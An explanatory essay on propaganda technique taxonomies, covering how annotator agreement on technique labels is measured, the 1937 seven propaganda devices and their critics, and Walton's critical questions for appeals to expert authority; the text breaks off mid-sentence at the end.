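# Propaganda technique taxonomies and the problem of applying them reliably

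## Technique labels and how agreement about them is measured

A propaganda technique is a named way of wording or arguing something to try to influence an audience. Examples include appeal to fear, appeal to authority and doubt. A taxonomy lists these techniques and defines each one, and some taxonomies group them under broader headings. Teachers have used these lists since the 1930s to help people recognise propaganda. Researchers now also use them to label passages in news articles, partly to train software to find similar passages. Both uses depend on people applying the labels consistently, which is harder than one would expect from reading the definitions.

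*Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues, 2019) defines appeal to fear as building support for an idea by making people anxious about an alternative, and gives the example "stop those refugees; they are terrorists". The sentence fits the paper's definition of name calling about as well, because it labels refugees as something the audience fears or hates. Anyone who marks it "appeal to fear" is claiming that the words are used here to persuade in a particular way. Whether refugees are in fact dangerous is a separate question, since a true warning can also frighten people.

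In the same list, appeal to authority means presenting a claim as true simply because an authority or expert supports it, with no other evidence. Doubt means questioning the credibility of someone or something, and the list's example is a candidate who asks of an opponent, "Is he ready to be the Mayor?" Both labels require more than spotting a word. To apply the authority label, a reader has to check that the passage offers no other evidence. To apply the doubt label, a reader has to judge whether a question like the candidate's is a smear or a reasonable thing to ask.

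### Propaganda, intent and wording

Most definitions of propaganda refer to the propagandist's aims. *Authoritarian Propaganda* (Huang and Chen, 2026), a survey of research on propaganda in authoritarian states, begins with the political scientist Harold Lasswell's 1927 definition, "the management of collective attitudes by the manipulation of significant symbols". The most widely cited contemporary definition, by Garth Jowett and Victoria O'Donnell, describes propaganda as a deliberate and systematic attempt to shape perceptions and direct behaviour towards the propagandist's own ends. Huang and Chen propose a wider definition, in which propaganda is political actors' deliberate use of communication to shape beliefs, including people's beliefs about what others believe, through either its content or the mere act of communicating. On that view, a slogan that nobody believes can still succeed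 by showing citizens how far the regime's organisation reaches. Lists of techniques don't cover this effect, because techniques concern content.

It is hard to tell from a text alone whether propaganda is deliberate, since a frightened neighbour and a paid agent can write the same sentence about refugees. *Findings of the NLP4IF-2019 Shared Task on Fine-Grained Propaganda Detection* (2019) gives this as a reason for studying techniques, noting that intent is not easy to prove but the language can be analysed. Da San Martino and colleagues likewise kept only techniques that a reader can judge from the text. They left out card stacking, the one-sided selection of facts, because a reader would need outside sources to detect it.

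Their definitions still refer to intent. Obfuscation requires "deliberately unclear words", and the definition of appeal to fear begins with "seeking to build support". An annotator who follows these definitions has to guess at the writer's purpose, though now from the wording and its immediate context.

The taxonomies discussed here are lists of wording and argument. Security analysts keep lists of what the people behind an influence operation do, such as opening fake accounts, buying advertising, or having many accounts post the same message at once. These lists may also call their entries "techniques". The evidence for a fake account is in registration data and posting patterns, and even a careful reading of a single post may reveal nothing about it.

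### Spans, annotators and gold labels

*LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) defines the labelling task formally. An annotator, the person who marks the text, receives the text, a set of categories and written guidelines. The annotator returns a set of annotations, each with a start and end position (the stretch between them is the span), a category and, optionally, a reason. The refugee sentence is 40 characters long without its full stop, so one annotation might cover characters 1 to 40 with the label "appeal to fear", and another might cover characters 31 to 40, the word "terrorists", with the label "name calling". Da San Martino and colleagues allowed such overlaps because, for instance, a passage that casts doubt on someone often uses name calling or loaded language (words with strong emotional implications) to reinforce the message. Two labels on one sentence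 therefore need not be a mistake, but annotators disagree when one records only the appeal to fear and another only the name calling.

Annotation guidelines are supposed to prevent disagreement between annotators. Jakub Piskorski and colleagues wrote a set in 2023 for news articles in several languages, and O'Connor (2025) reproduces part of it in *Annotations and tasks*, a set of university course slides. Annotators should leave a passage unmarked if they doubt that it contains a technique, and should mark the minimal amount of text when unsure how far a span extends. They should put aside their own opinions on the topic, use no outside knowledge, and keep the task separate from fact-checking. When an article quotes someone, they should judge the quotation from the speaker's point of view, not the journalist's. These rules are sensible, but under the rule about doubt, two people who read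 a passage the same way can still label it differently, because one needs to be surer than the other before marking anything. Because of problems like this, O'Connor describes guideline writing as a cycle in which researchers draft the rules, have people annotate a little, discuss the disagreements and revise.

Researchers then need one final version of the labels. For the 2019 corpus (a collection of texts, here with labels), two annotators marked each article separately, then met with a third person, the consolidator, to discuss every instance and settle the result. This stage, called consolidation, produces the gold labels. Researchers treat these as correct when they score a person or a system, though they are judgments that a few trained people agreed on.

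### Reliability and validity

The content analyst Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, defines reliability as "the ability to rely on something", in this case the data that annotators generate. Researchers test it by having several people label the same text independently and measuring how often they agree. Validity is whether the label captures what it is supposed to capture.

Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, treat reliability as a precondition for showing validity. If annotators are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the scheme does not suit the material. Agreement does not guarantee validity, though, since two observers "may well share the same prejudice". For example, if a guideline told annotators to mark an appeal to fear wherever the word "terrorist" occurs, they would agree almost perfectly but would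 wrongly mark every neutral court report that used the word. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, likewise say that high agreement is necessary but not sufficient for good labels in datasets generally. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a survey of agreement measures, warns that low agreement may reflect real ambiguity in the material rather than careless work.

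### Correcting for chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items to which two people give the same label. If two annotators decide whether each of 100 sentences contains an appeal to fear, and they make the same decision on 90, their raw agreement is 90%.

| | B says yes | B says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says yes | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| A says no | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

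The two annotators both say yes to 4 of the 100 sentences and both say no to 84, so their raw agreement is 88%. Each says yes 10% of the time. If they answered at random at that rate, both would say yes to 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of sentences and no to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so they would agree on 82% by chance.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the annotators in fact reached:

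κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.88 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means the annotators agree less often than expected by chance.

Kappa is low in large part because the label is rare. If appeals to fear were common, with both annotators saying yes to 44 sentences and no to another 44, the same twelve disagreements would still give 88% raw agreement, but chance agreement would fall to 50% and kappa would rise to 0.76. When a label is rare, almost all the agreement is on sentences that neither annotator labels. Chance agreement is then high, so each disagreement lowers kappa more. Artstein and Poesio give an extreme case in which 95% of items belong to one category. Two annotators labelling at random in those proportions would agree 90.5%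 of the time, so an observed agreement of 90% is worse than chance.

Statisticians call the combination of high raw agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox, and some regard it as a defect of the measure. James describes an alternative, Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently so that it is more stable when categories are unequal. On the hundred sentences above, AC1 is about 0.85, much higher than kappa, but kappa seems the better guide here. At least one annotator marked 16 sentences, and both marked only four of them. Someone who wants to know whether people can recognise an appeal to fear will care far more about those 16 than about the 84 that neither marked.

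A hundred sentences is also a small sample when so few contain the technique. The 95% confidence interval around the coefficient of 0.33 runs from roughly 0.04 to 0.62, or from near chance to respectable agreement. James recommends reporting such intervals because a coefficient alone looks more precise than it is.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement one would expect by chance:

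α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives a formula for two observers and a yes-or-no judgement. Applied to the hundred sentences, it gives an alpha of about 0.34, practically the same as kappa. Alpha's advantages are that it works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, and that it can treat some disagreements as worse than others. For example, a researcher could count confusing loaded language with name calling as a small disagreement and confusing loaded language with appeal to authority as a large one.

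The usual minimum for alpha is 0.667, which comes from Krippendorff, who accepted it only for tentative conclusions and wanted 0.8 for firmer ones. *Inter-Coder Agreement*, a chapter in an online textbook on text analysis, gives an example with an alpha of 0.634 and judges it too low. The two annotators above scored 0.33, far below that minimum, but this counts as "fair" on the looser verbal scale for kappa that Landis and Koch published in 1977. James notes that no set of thresholds is universally accepted and that some researchers consider fixed cut-offs too rigid for subjective tasks. A threshold is still useful as a warning, but an adjective such as "fair" means little unless the reader also knows how common the label was.

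### Measuring agreement on spans

In the example so far, the annotators labelled 100 ready-made sentences. With free spans, they choose where each technique begins and ends, so there is no fixed list of items. *Survey of Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis Datasets* (2022), which covers a similar labelling task, explains that kappa is unsuitable here because calculating it requires the number of cases in which nobody found anything, and a text does not contain a definite number of non-spans. Kappa therefore changes with how one counts them. If both annotators had left 984 passages unmarked, instead of the 84 in the table, kappa would be 0.39, although their judgements about fear would be exactly the same.

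The common way out is to ignore the empty cases. Treat annotator A's labels as gold and score annotator B against them. Precision is the share of B's labels that are right, here 4 out of 10. Recall is the share of the gold labels that B found, also 4 out of 10. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

That gives an F1 of 0.4. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two numbers, so an annotator can't get a high score by overusing a label. Someone who marked every sentence as an appeal to fear would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.1, for an F1 of only 0.18. Swapping A and B swaps precision with recall and leaves F1 unchanged, so F1 can measure agreement between two annotators of equal standing as well as score a system against a gold label. It does not correct for chance agreement.

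Scoring spans also requires a rule for what counts as a match. Under a strict rule, only spans with identical boundaries match. Da San Martino and colleagues instead gave partial credit in proportion to the number of characters that two spans with the same label share. Suppose the gold label is an appeal to fear covering all 40 characters of the refugee sentence, and a system marks only the 19 characters of "they are terrorists" as an appeal to fear. Precision is 19/19, recall is 19/40, and F1 is about 0.64. If the system had marked the same words as name calling, it would have scored zero.

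A system that finds the right words but misnames the technique gets the same zero as one that finds nothing. Kasner and colleagues therefore also compute a "soft" F1 that ignores the category, and the gap between the soft and ordinary scores shows how much of the error comes from naming. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020), another propaganda detection competition, had a separate naming task, which gave teams passages already marked as propaganda and asked only which technique each contained. F1 scores from such a task are not comparable with scores for finding and naming together, because naming alone is easier.

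Yann Mathet and colleagues designed gamma, published in 2015, for free spans. It finds the best pairing of two annotators' spans and adds a penalty for each difference in position or label and for each span with no plausible partner. It then compares the total with what chance would produce. A score of 1 means identical annotations, and lower scores mean more disagreement, with no lower limit. If two people mark overlapping parts of the refugee sentence as an appeal to fear, the difference in boundaries lowers the score slightly. If one of them labels it name calling instead, the score drops further.

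Gamma is undefined when one annotator marks nothing in a text, as Kasner and colleagues point out, so researchers have to skip such texts or score them separately. James adds that gamma has no standard scale of interpretation, because its values depend heavily on how the task is set up. The 0.667 threshold that people apply to alpha therefore cannot simply be used to judge gamma, including the score of only about 0.3 that independent annotators of the 2019 corpus reached. Da San Martino and colleagues computed gamma once on the spans alone and once on spans and labels together, which helps to separate disagreement about where a technique occurs from disagreement about which technique it is.

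## 1937-1942: the seven propaganda devices and their first critics

The journalist Clyde Miller wrote the first list of propaganda techniques to reach a mass audience. He intended it for teachers and their pupils. Miller had personal reasons for distrusting propaganda. As a reporter in Cleveland in 1918, he was a leading prosecution witness against the socialist Eugene Debs, who went to prison for a speech against the war. According to Schiffrin's *Fighting Disinformation in the 1930s* (2022), Miller then spent six months in France, decided that Debs was right about the war, and lobbied for his release. By 1935 Miller was an associate professor at Teachers College, Columbia University, lecturing on propaganda and public opinion.

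The list grew out of those lectures. Sproule (2001) traced its early versions in *Authorship and Origins of the Seven Propaganda Devices*. One draft, which Miller probably finished in autumn 1936 for a yearbook of school administrators, had six devices. It lacked "plain folks", the politician's pose as an ordinary person, and had "flag waving" where the final list has "transfer". At about the same time, Miller and an assistant, Violet Edwards, published all seven devices, still including flag waving, in a teacher's guide to that year's presidential campaign. Hobbs and McGee reproduce the guide's list in *Teaching about Propaganda*. It defines flag waving as the use of any symbol that people recognise and respect, and its example is President Roosevelt's use of the horse and buggy as a symbol when he spoke about a Supreme Court decision against his New Deal programme. "Transfer" is a better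 name for so broad a device. The 2019 list of eighteen techniques also includes flag waving, but there it means an appeal to national or group feeling.

In 1937 Edward Filene, a Boston department-store owner who feared that Americans could no longer evaluate information thoughtfully, gave Miller money to start an organisation to study the problem. The Institute for Propaganda Analysis (1938) reported the grant as $10,000 in the first collected volume of its bulletins. Hobbs and McGee's figure of more than $1 million is hard to believe, since the Institute ran out of money within five years. Miller oversaw the monthly bulletin, and Sproule says he was short of material that autumn and filled the early issues with adapted teaching notes. The seven devices appeared, unsigned, in the second issue, in November 1937.

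### The seven devices

The Institute for Propaganda Analysis' article *How to Detect Propaganda* (1937) opens by claiming that propaganda fools people mainly because they fail to recognise it. If that is right, teaching people to recognise the devices should protect them. Miller attributed the devices' power to their appeal to emotion rather than reason. He defined each one and gave examples from the news or advertising.

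| Device | What the propagandist does | Example from 1937 |
|---|---|---|
| Name calling | Gives a person, group or idea a bad name, so that people condemn it without examining the evidence | "Roosevelt is a red. Defeat his program." |
| Glittering generalities | Ties a programme to "virtue words", so that people approve it without examining the evidence | Using "the right to work" or "social justice" to sell a labour policy |
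| Transfer | Carries the authority and prestige of something people revere over to something else | A cartoon in which Uncle Sam disapproves of a budget for unemployment relief |
| Testimonial | Has someone vouch for a product or policy, or speak against it | "When I feel tired, I smoke a Camel" |
| Plain folks | Wins trust by appearing to be just like the audience | Candidates who pitch hay, go fishing and raid the kitchen for apple pie |
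| Card stacking | Omits, distorts or invents facts to favour one side | Publicity that turns a mediocre candidate into "an intellectual titan" |
| Band wagon | Urges people to follow the crowd | "Don't throw your vote away. Vote for our candidate." |

Miller's list has no separate entry for fear. He put it under name calling, where the propagandist "appeals to our hate and fear". One of his examples concerns Al Smith, who had run for president: "Al Smith is a Catholic. He must never be President." Smith's opponents implied that he would take orders from the pope. A present-day annotator would have to decide whether that is name calling, an appeal to fear, or both, but Miller's readers did not, because he treated frightening people as part of what a bad name does. His arrangement leaves out warnings that frighten without using a bad name, such as a claim that a new tax will leave families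 hungry. Miller also wrote that the band wagon draws on a group's shared "fears and hatreds", and he ended the article by saying that propagandists would influence few opinions without appeals to emotions, including fear.

Two of the devices rely on authority. In transfer, the authority comes from a revered institution or symbol, such as the church or the flag, and in testimonial it comes from somebody's word. The two overlap even in Miller's own text, which counts a church's approval of a campaign as transfer, although such approval is also a kind of testimonial. The person who testifies need not be an expert. The Camel smoker, for example, speaks only as someone who gets tired. The 2019 label "appeal to authority" covers this case too, because Da San Martino and colleagues included endorsements by people who are not authorities.

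None of the seven devices covers doubt, which the Institute instead taught readers to practise on themselves. The nearest are name calling and the "counter-testimonial", in which somebody speaks against a thing, as in Miller's example of people who declare a union leader's plan to be bad. The 2019 example of doubt, the question about the would-be mayor, contains no bad name and no witness. A reader with only the seven devices would have to call it card stacking or leave it unlabelled.

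Miller conceded that card stacking was "hardest to detect", partly because readers may lack the information to expose the lie. Da San Martino and colleagues dropped it from their list 82 years later for much the same reason.

### Marking the devices in Father Coughlin's speeches

The Institute's best-known use of the list was *The Fine Art of Propaganda* (Lee and Lee, 1939), a study of Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest in Detroit whose antisemitic radio talks had an estimated 30 million listeners. The sociologist Alfred McClung Lee and the anthropologist Elizabeth Briant Lee wrote the study and cut the definition of each device to a single sentence. Testimonial, for example, became having "some respected or hated person" say that something is good or bad.

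The Lees also gave readers questions to ask about each device. For a testimonial, readers should ask who is speaking, why that person should be considered an expert or a reliable judge of the subject, and what the idea amounts to without the endorsement. The Lees allowed that quoting a doctor or a minister may be a fair way to emphasise an accurate idea. They considered it unfair when the source is untrustworthy, the propagandist distorts what a good source said, or the source never made the statement. A reader can't check the last two from the passage alone.

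To mark the devices, the Lees used small pictures. *The Iconography of Propaganda Analysis* (1995) reprints their key:

- a thumb turned down for name calling
- a glittering gem, which may or may not be worth anything, for glittering generality
- an ancient actor's mask for transfer
- a seal and ribbons for testimonial
- an old shoe for plain folks
- an ace of spades for card stacking
- a bandmaster's hat and baton for band wagon

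Schiffrin describes how the Institute placed these icons after phrases in the speeches, so that a reader of Coughlin's text would see a device labelled every few words. This is recognisably span annotation, but an icon marks roughly where a device ends and not where it begins. The one-sentence definitions also give no rule for choosing between two devices that both fit a phrase. That would matter to anyone counting the icons, but the Lees wanted readers to separate each trick from the idea behind it and judge the idea on its merits.

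One of the Lees' examples is Coughlin's use of "democracy". A listener assumes that the speaker means the same thing by the word as he does, and becomes less wary. He may then accept the "Corporate State", which the Lees considered anti-democratic, under a democratic name.

The Lees claimed that the devices were workable and that "Anyone can use them", citing experience with analysts, businessmen, teachers and students. This claim is about ease of use and does not show that two people will apply the same label to the same phrase.

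### A million schoolchildren

The book sold some 30,000 copies, but the list reached the public mainly through schools. Edgar Dale, an education professor on the Institute's board, praised Miller for reducing complicated fallacies to terms that a fourteen-year-old could understand. Dale later attributed the movement's quick popularity to its "seven neat, easily understood principles". Pupils at a high school in the Bronx wrote a play called "Snow White and the Seven Propaganda Devices", in which a chorus of devices sang about setting the audience's brain "a-reeling".

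More than 400 high schools, colleges and universities took part in the Institute's experimental study programme in its first year. By the Institute's own estimate, one million schoolchildren were using its methods within a few years, but that figure covers anything from a term's work to a single lesson. Schiffrin's figure of about 2,500 teachers who corresponded with the Institute is a better measure of serious interest.

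Some of the lessons were ambitious. Hobbs and McGee describe how pupils of Helen Davis, an English teacher in New York, examined "In Defense of Hitler", a student's letter in the magazine *Scholastic*. They checked it for factual errors and prejudice, wrote replies, voted on the best and sent them to the magazine. The editors later published their own analysis and drew up an editorial policy on fascism. Hobbs and McGee suspect that pupils in other schools may simply have memorised the names of the seven devices for a test.

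### Overlapping categories and thin definitions

Social scientists were more critical. Harold Lasswell was then developing quantitative content analysis, in which researchers sort the contents of many texts into categories and count them. Sproule notes that the devices were no use for this because they obviously overlapped. The Institute's own texts show how much. In 1936 Miller and Edwards's best illustration of testimonial was the straw vote, an informal poll, because seeing many people support a candidate wins the candidate more votes, but this is a band wagon by the 1937 definitions. Card stacking overlaps with testimonial because it includes offering "false testimony", and the Lees wrote that the band wagon works with the aid of all the other devices.

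Overlap between the devices does little harm in a classroom. Whether a pupil calls the church's endorsement a transfer or a testimonial, the next step is to ask what the proposal is worth without the church. But if one researcher files such endorsements under transfer and another under testimonial, they will get different counts from the same speeches. Sproule defends Miller by arguing that Miller designed the list as a critical aid and never as a research instrument. That seems right, but anyone who uses Miller's categories for counting has to revise them first.

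The other scholarly complaint was that the definitions were too thin. Robert Lynd, a Columbia sociologist on the board, passed on a student's remark that the November issue read like a high-school freshman's attempt to summarise Lasswell. Leonard Doob, a psychologist of propaganda who also sat on the board, later said that after the war he would not have dreamed of using the devices in scholarly work. Sproule agrees that Miller's descriptions were thin and thinks the Institute never improved on them much. That judgment undervalues the Lees' work a little, because their questions about expertise and their list of three unfair uses of testimonial are more precise than anything in the 1937 article, even if the definitions got shorter.

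Edward Bernays, a pioneer of public relations, called the Institute's approach "superficial and unscientific". Miller defended the Institute by naming the distinguished scholars on its board. Bauer (2024), who quotes this reply in *Glittering Generalities*, a study of the Institute's archives, points out that it was a case of transfer, one of the seven devices.

### Whether knowing the devices protected anyone

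Miller's opening claim, that people are fooled because they fail to recognise propaganda, could be tested by experiment. In a 1939 study of teaching resistance to propaganda, Wayland Osborn concluded that people could have a high degree of knowledge and intelligence and still be "highly susceptible to propaganda influences". *The NEA's de-emphasis of propaganda in its promotion of critical thinking* (2016), a blog post, traces the study's effect on the National Council for the Social Studies, an American teachers' body. The Council's 1937 yearbook, *Education Against Propaganda*, had concentrated on teaching students about propaganda techniques. In the 1942 yearbook, Howard Anderson and Hilda Taba cited Osborn and judged that approach too narrow because it had not made students less susceptible. Taba added that it was merely negative, since it taught pupils to fend off other people's bad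 arguments but did little to help them build good ones.

On its own, Osborn's conclusion is weaker than the yearbook's verdict. It shows that well-informed, clever people can be fooled, but such people may never have had a lesson on name calling.

Sproule concludes from the later research that knowing the devices "did not reliably prevent" propaganda from changing attitudes. He cites Gordon Allport and Helene Veltfort (1943), Rex Collier (1944), Roger Brown (1958) and Roy Wood and colleagues (1970). Collier studied the effect of propaganda on people who had first examined it critically, and Wood's group studied how learning about techniques affected people's later reactions to propaganda. Sproule gives no effect sizes, and "not reliably" allows that the lessons helped some people some of the time. Still, the finding counts against Miller's diagnosis, because a person can recognise a cigarette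 testimonial as a device and still come away liking the brand. Researchers have taken up the question again in the 2020s, with present-day training in spotting techniques.

### Cynicism, and good and bad ends

As war approached, critics began to worry that the lessons made people too suspicious. The columnist Max Lerner accused the Institute of turning Americans into a "nation of amateur detectives" who looked for hidden propaganda in every attempt to alert them to Nazi strategy. He wrote that the resulting "universal skepticism" helped Hitler by making the country indecisive. Lerner objected because the Institute analysed British propaganda as well as German. Teachers had a milder version of the same worry. Howard Cummings, writing about propaganda lessons in 1939, reported that their most frequent objection was that pupils became "cynical and 'smarty'".

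Miller replied in 1941 that perhaps two students in 50 might go through a temporary spell of "defeatism, fatalism or cynicism", and that the lessons strengthened the great majority's belief in democracy. His figure appears to be a teacher's estimate, and it concerns pupils, whereas Lerner was talking about the whole nation. But Lerner offered no measurements either, and his charge is difficult to reconcile with the experiments. If knowing the devices did so little to stop propaganda from changing people's minds, it is hard to see how it could have paralysed a country. Lerner's charge and the experimental results could both be true only if the lessons left people distrusting everything they read while still being persuaded by it.

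The Institute's answer to cynicism was to make students examine themselves. Miller thought that "merely to detect propaganda and go no further may be worse than useless". In December 1937, a month after it published the devices, the Institute published "Some ABC's of Propaganda Analysis", which the Lees later arranged as seven rules from A to G. Readers should find the conflict behind a piece of propaganda, notice their own reaction to it, and concentrate on current issues. They should doubt that "your opinions are 'your very own'", since their opinions come largely from family, church, class and neighbourhood. They should then evaluate their own propaganda, gather facts about the propagandist's interests before reaching a conclusion, and beware of words so vague that they mean something different to everyone. To illustrate the last rule, the bulletin used the example of a newspaper columnist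 who took two political speeches and replaced every fine-sounding word he could not define with "blah". One of them then began "Blah and Blah should mean a Blah-blah of the blah of blah".

Students also wrote an "intellectual autobiography", listing what they believed, whom they got each belief from, how long they had held it and their best reasons for keeping it. The Institute later called a similar exercise the life history method. During discussions, two or three members of a group watched the others and reported which devices they used. Hobbs and McGee think these exercises were the more valuable half of the Institute's teaching and anticipated modern media literacy. They can only speculate about why the exercises faded while the seven devices survived. One of their suggestions is that local religious and political leaders may have objected to lessons that treated a pupil's own family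 as a source of propaganda.

Identifying the devices does not show whether a piece of propaganda serves a good cause. Miller had observed that the conservative Hearst newspapers applied bad names to communists and the communist *Daily Worker* did the same to conservatives. The sociologist William Garber objected in 1942 that attention to verbal tricks ignored the society that made them possible. The Institute replied that detection is one step and moral judgement another. In its first bulletin, it had proposed a test for the second step: propaganda is acceptable if it "tends to preserve and extend democracy". Democracy here meant political, economic, social and religious freedom.

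Bauer's criticism bears on this test. He argues that the Institute built its own progressive politics into the meaning of democracy. For instance, it counted the freedom to organise for better working conditions as an economic freedom, when collective bargaining had been legally protected for only two years and was still fiercely contested. The Institute's founders also assumed that an undeceived public would reach progressive conclusions by itself. On that assumption, if people disagreed, something must have interfered with their thinking, and the Institute blamed propaganda. Political opponents then appear to be distorting the truth when they may simply want something else. Bauer calls this treating disagreement as an "epistemological threat", or a threat to knowledge. His best evidence is a letter of November 1937 in which Miller hoped that a dispassionate tone would lead "more conservative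 readers" to accept analyses that might otherwise provoke emotional reactions. Miller did not consider that these readers might have rational grounds for rejecting the analyses.

The Institute's classroom advice is some evidence on the other side, since it told discussion leaders never to suggest conclusions, to help members see why they differed, and to record where a group "agreed to disagree". The Institute also published an analysis of communist propaganda in 1939, over Doob's objections, though Bauer shows that it did so partly because it was worried about its reputation for bias. His argument seems sound about the democracy test but weaker about the devices, which people of any politics could find in their opponents' speeches or their own.

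By then the Institute's leaders were tiring of the list. Early in 1938 Hadley Cantril, its president, complained that "we are wearing the seven propaganda devices to a frazzle", and by 1939 the bulletin had mostly stopped labelling devices and instead reported who was behind each campaign and why. The Institute suspended its work in January 1942. Its board said it feared that opponents of the war effort would misuse its analyses, but Miller said privately that subscriptions had fallen and there was no money left. Sproule thinks politics did more than the scholarly objections to push the devices out of schools, since liberals now wanted to rally opinion against Hitler. Many teachers who gave up the devices turned to critical thinking exercises, in which pupils related premises to conclusions in hypothetical or non-political cases.

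## 1942-2018: longer lists, and when an appeal to authority or fear is legitimate

The Institute closed in 1942, but its seven devices stayed in use and later authors added to them. Garth Jowett and Victoria O'Donnell's 1986 textbook *Propaganda and Persuasion* made techniques one step in a ten-step analysis that also covers the organisation behind a campaign, its audience and its results. Anthony Weston's *A Rulebook for Arguments*, a short student handbook, ends with a list of common fallacies, or types of bad argument. The US Army's 1979 field manual on psychological operations has an appendix of techniques for soldiers who had to produce propaganda as well as recognise the enemy's. Wikipedia's editors drew on such material for a list that anyone could extend. It had 67 entries in February 2019, according to *SemEval-2020 Task 11*, and 69 when Da San Martino and colleagues looked that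 May.

These numbers are a poor measure of how much propaganda each list covers. Da San Martino and colleagues, who counted at least 24 techniques in Weston's handbook, explain that some authors leave techniques out, while others define one technique broadly enough to include several from another author's list. *Detecting Propaganda Techniques in Memes* (2021) cites one author who discusses only the smear. Miller's name calling included frightening people, whereas Wikipedia has separate entries for appeal to fear, appeal to prejudice, and "fear, uncertainty and doubt", a 1970s computer industry phrase for sales talk that made customers nervous about a rival's machines. Some of Wikipedia's other entries are not kinds of wording. The foot-in-the-door technique, for example, is a small request that prepares someone for a bigger one, and nobody could mark it in a news article.

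The longer lists mix faults of argument, appeals to emotion and features of style. Attacking a position that the opponent does not hold (the straw man) is a fault of argument, flag waving is an appeal to emotion, and slogans and repetition are features of style. Readers need a different kind of judgement for each. They can find a slogan by looking at the words, but they have to decide that an argument fails before they can call it faulty. The mixture comes from the lists' sources. *Findings of the NLP4IF-2019 Shared Task on Fine-Grained Propaganda Detection* credits its definition of loaded language to an early page of Weston's handbook, where Weston advises students on writing, long before the list of fallacies.

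Lists of faulty arguments usually include appeal to authority, but the sources disagree about whether it is a fault. Weston has a chapter teaching students to argue from sources, provided the sources are informed, impartial and checked against each other. The Army manual, whose wording Wikipedia's list closely follows, defines appeal to authority as citing prominent figures in support of a position, which also describes most ordinary citation. Doubt, the technique of questioning someone's credibility, is hard to classify for a similar reason, since it may be a sound argument about a witness or a mere insinuation.

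### Hamblin on textbook fallacies

In *Fallacies* (1970), the Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin examined how logic textbooks treated bad arguments. They usually defined a fallacy as an argument that seems valid but is not, where "valid" means that the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. Hamblin complained that textbook writers copied each other's lists and examples, and that many of the entries did not fit their own definition. Arguing in a circle, for instance, is valid, because a conclusion that is already among the premises must be true if they are.

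Appeal to authority raises the opposite difficulty. It is deductively invalid, since any expert can be wrong, but so are almost all the arguments people rely on outside mathematics, including a doctor's diagnosis from symptoms. If every invalid argument were a fallacy, it would be fallacious to believe a railway timetable. Hamblin observed that argument from authority had historically appeared in lists of good arguments about as often as in lists of fallacies.

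Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci (2015) point out in *The Fake, the Flimsy, and the Fallacious* that most specialists in argumentation have since given up the old definition, though popular books on critical thinking still print the old lists. Propaganda researchers who took techniques from handbooks also needed a way to tell a bad appeal to an expert from a good one.

### Walton's questions for an expert

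The Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton offered one. Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, sets out the argument from expert opinion as follows, where E is the expert, S a subject and A a claim:

- E is an expert in subject S, which contains A.
- E asserts that A is true.
- Therefore A is true.

Walton regards this as a reasonable but defeasible form of argument, meaning that it holds unless new information defeats it. He pairs it with six critical questions. If someone asks one and gets no adequate answer, the argument lapses, and each good answer makes it stronger.

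Suppose newspapers in two towns print the same sentence, "Dr Reyes, a toxicologist, says the town's water is safe to drink," but Dr Reyes is a different person in each town.

| Walton's question | First town | Second town |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise: how credible is she as an expert? | She has studied water contamination for 20 years | She took a degree 20 years ago and has never practised |
| Field: is she an expert in the field of the claim? | Yes, drinking water | No, her degree concerned pesticides in soil |
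| Opinion: what did she say that implies the claim? | "Every sample met the legal limits" | "I haven't heard of any complaints" |
| Trustworthiness: is she personally reliable? | She has no stake in the answer | The water company pays her |
| Consistency: do other experts agree? | Two other laboratories do | The county's toxicologists do not |
| Backup evidence: what is her opinion based on? | Forty samples taken last month | No tests |

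The citation is sound only in the first town, but a reader can't tell from the printed sentence alone which town he is in. The 2019 definition of appeal to authority fits the citation equally well in both newspapers.

Sometimes a reader can spot a suspect appeal to authority from the text alone. Walton says that one of the most common failures in political argument and newsmagazines is to cite "experts" without naming them or any institution that a reader could trace. This is only a warning sign, though, because the unnamed experts may exist and be right.

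Walton also writes that laypeople tend to defer to experts, and that a clever speaker can exploit this by making anyone who asks a question look presumptuous. On this account, an appeal to authority is manipulative when it discourages the six questions. Quoting an expert does not by itself discourage them, and naming the expert and saying what she tested makes them easier to ask.

Walton's scheme also helps with the technique called doubt, which includes questioning whether an expert is trustworthy. Walton found that some critical questions defeat an argument merely by being asked, while others have no effect until the questioner backs them with evidence. In the version that he and Thomas Gordon built for Carneades, a computer model of argument, the person relying on an expert must be ready to show that her opinion rests on evidence, but a critic who calls her untrustworthy has to support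 the charge. By that standard, asking "Is he ready to be the Mayor?" is fair if the speaker gives reasons and a smear if there are none. The reasons may be in another paragraph, or in last week's newspaper. Discrediting the expert also doesn't settle whether the claim is true. The water may still be safe even if the water company is paying the second Dr Reyes.

Other philosophers think Walton is too generous to experts. Moti Mizrahi argued in 2013 that arguments from expert opinion are weak even when their premises are true, citing evidence that experts are only slightly more accurate than chance. The journalist David Freedman (2010) wrote that about two thirds of the findings in leading medical journals turn out to be wrong. Walton takes such findings seriously but concludes that people should question experts rather than dismiss them. That seems the better conclusion, because poor forecasts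 and unreliable medical findings are reasons to distrust forecasters and single studies but have little bearing on a chemist who reports what was in a water sample.

*Towards an empirically informed normative Bayesian scheme-based account*, an article on arguments from expert opinion, faults Walton's questions for taking too little notice of research on how experts perform, and proposes to repair them with probability theory. The basic idea is that an expert's word should count according to how much likelier she is to say something if it is true than if it is false:

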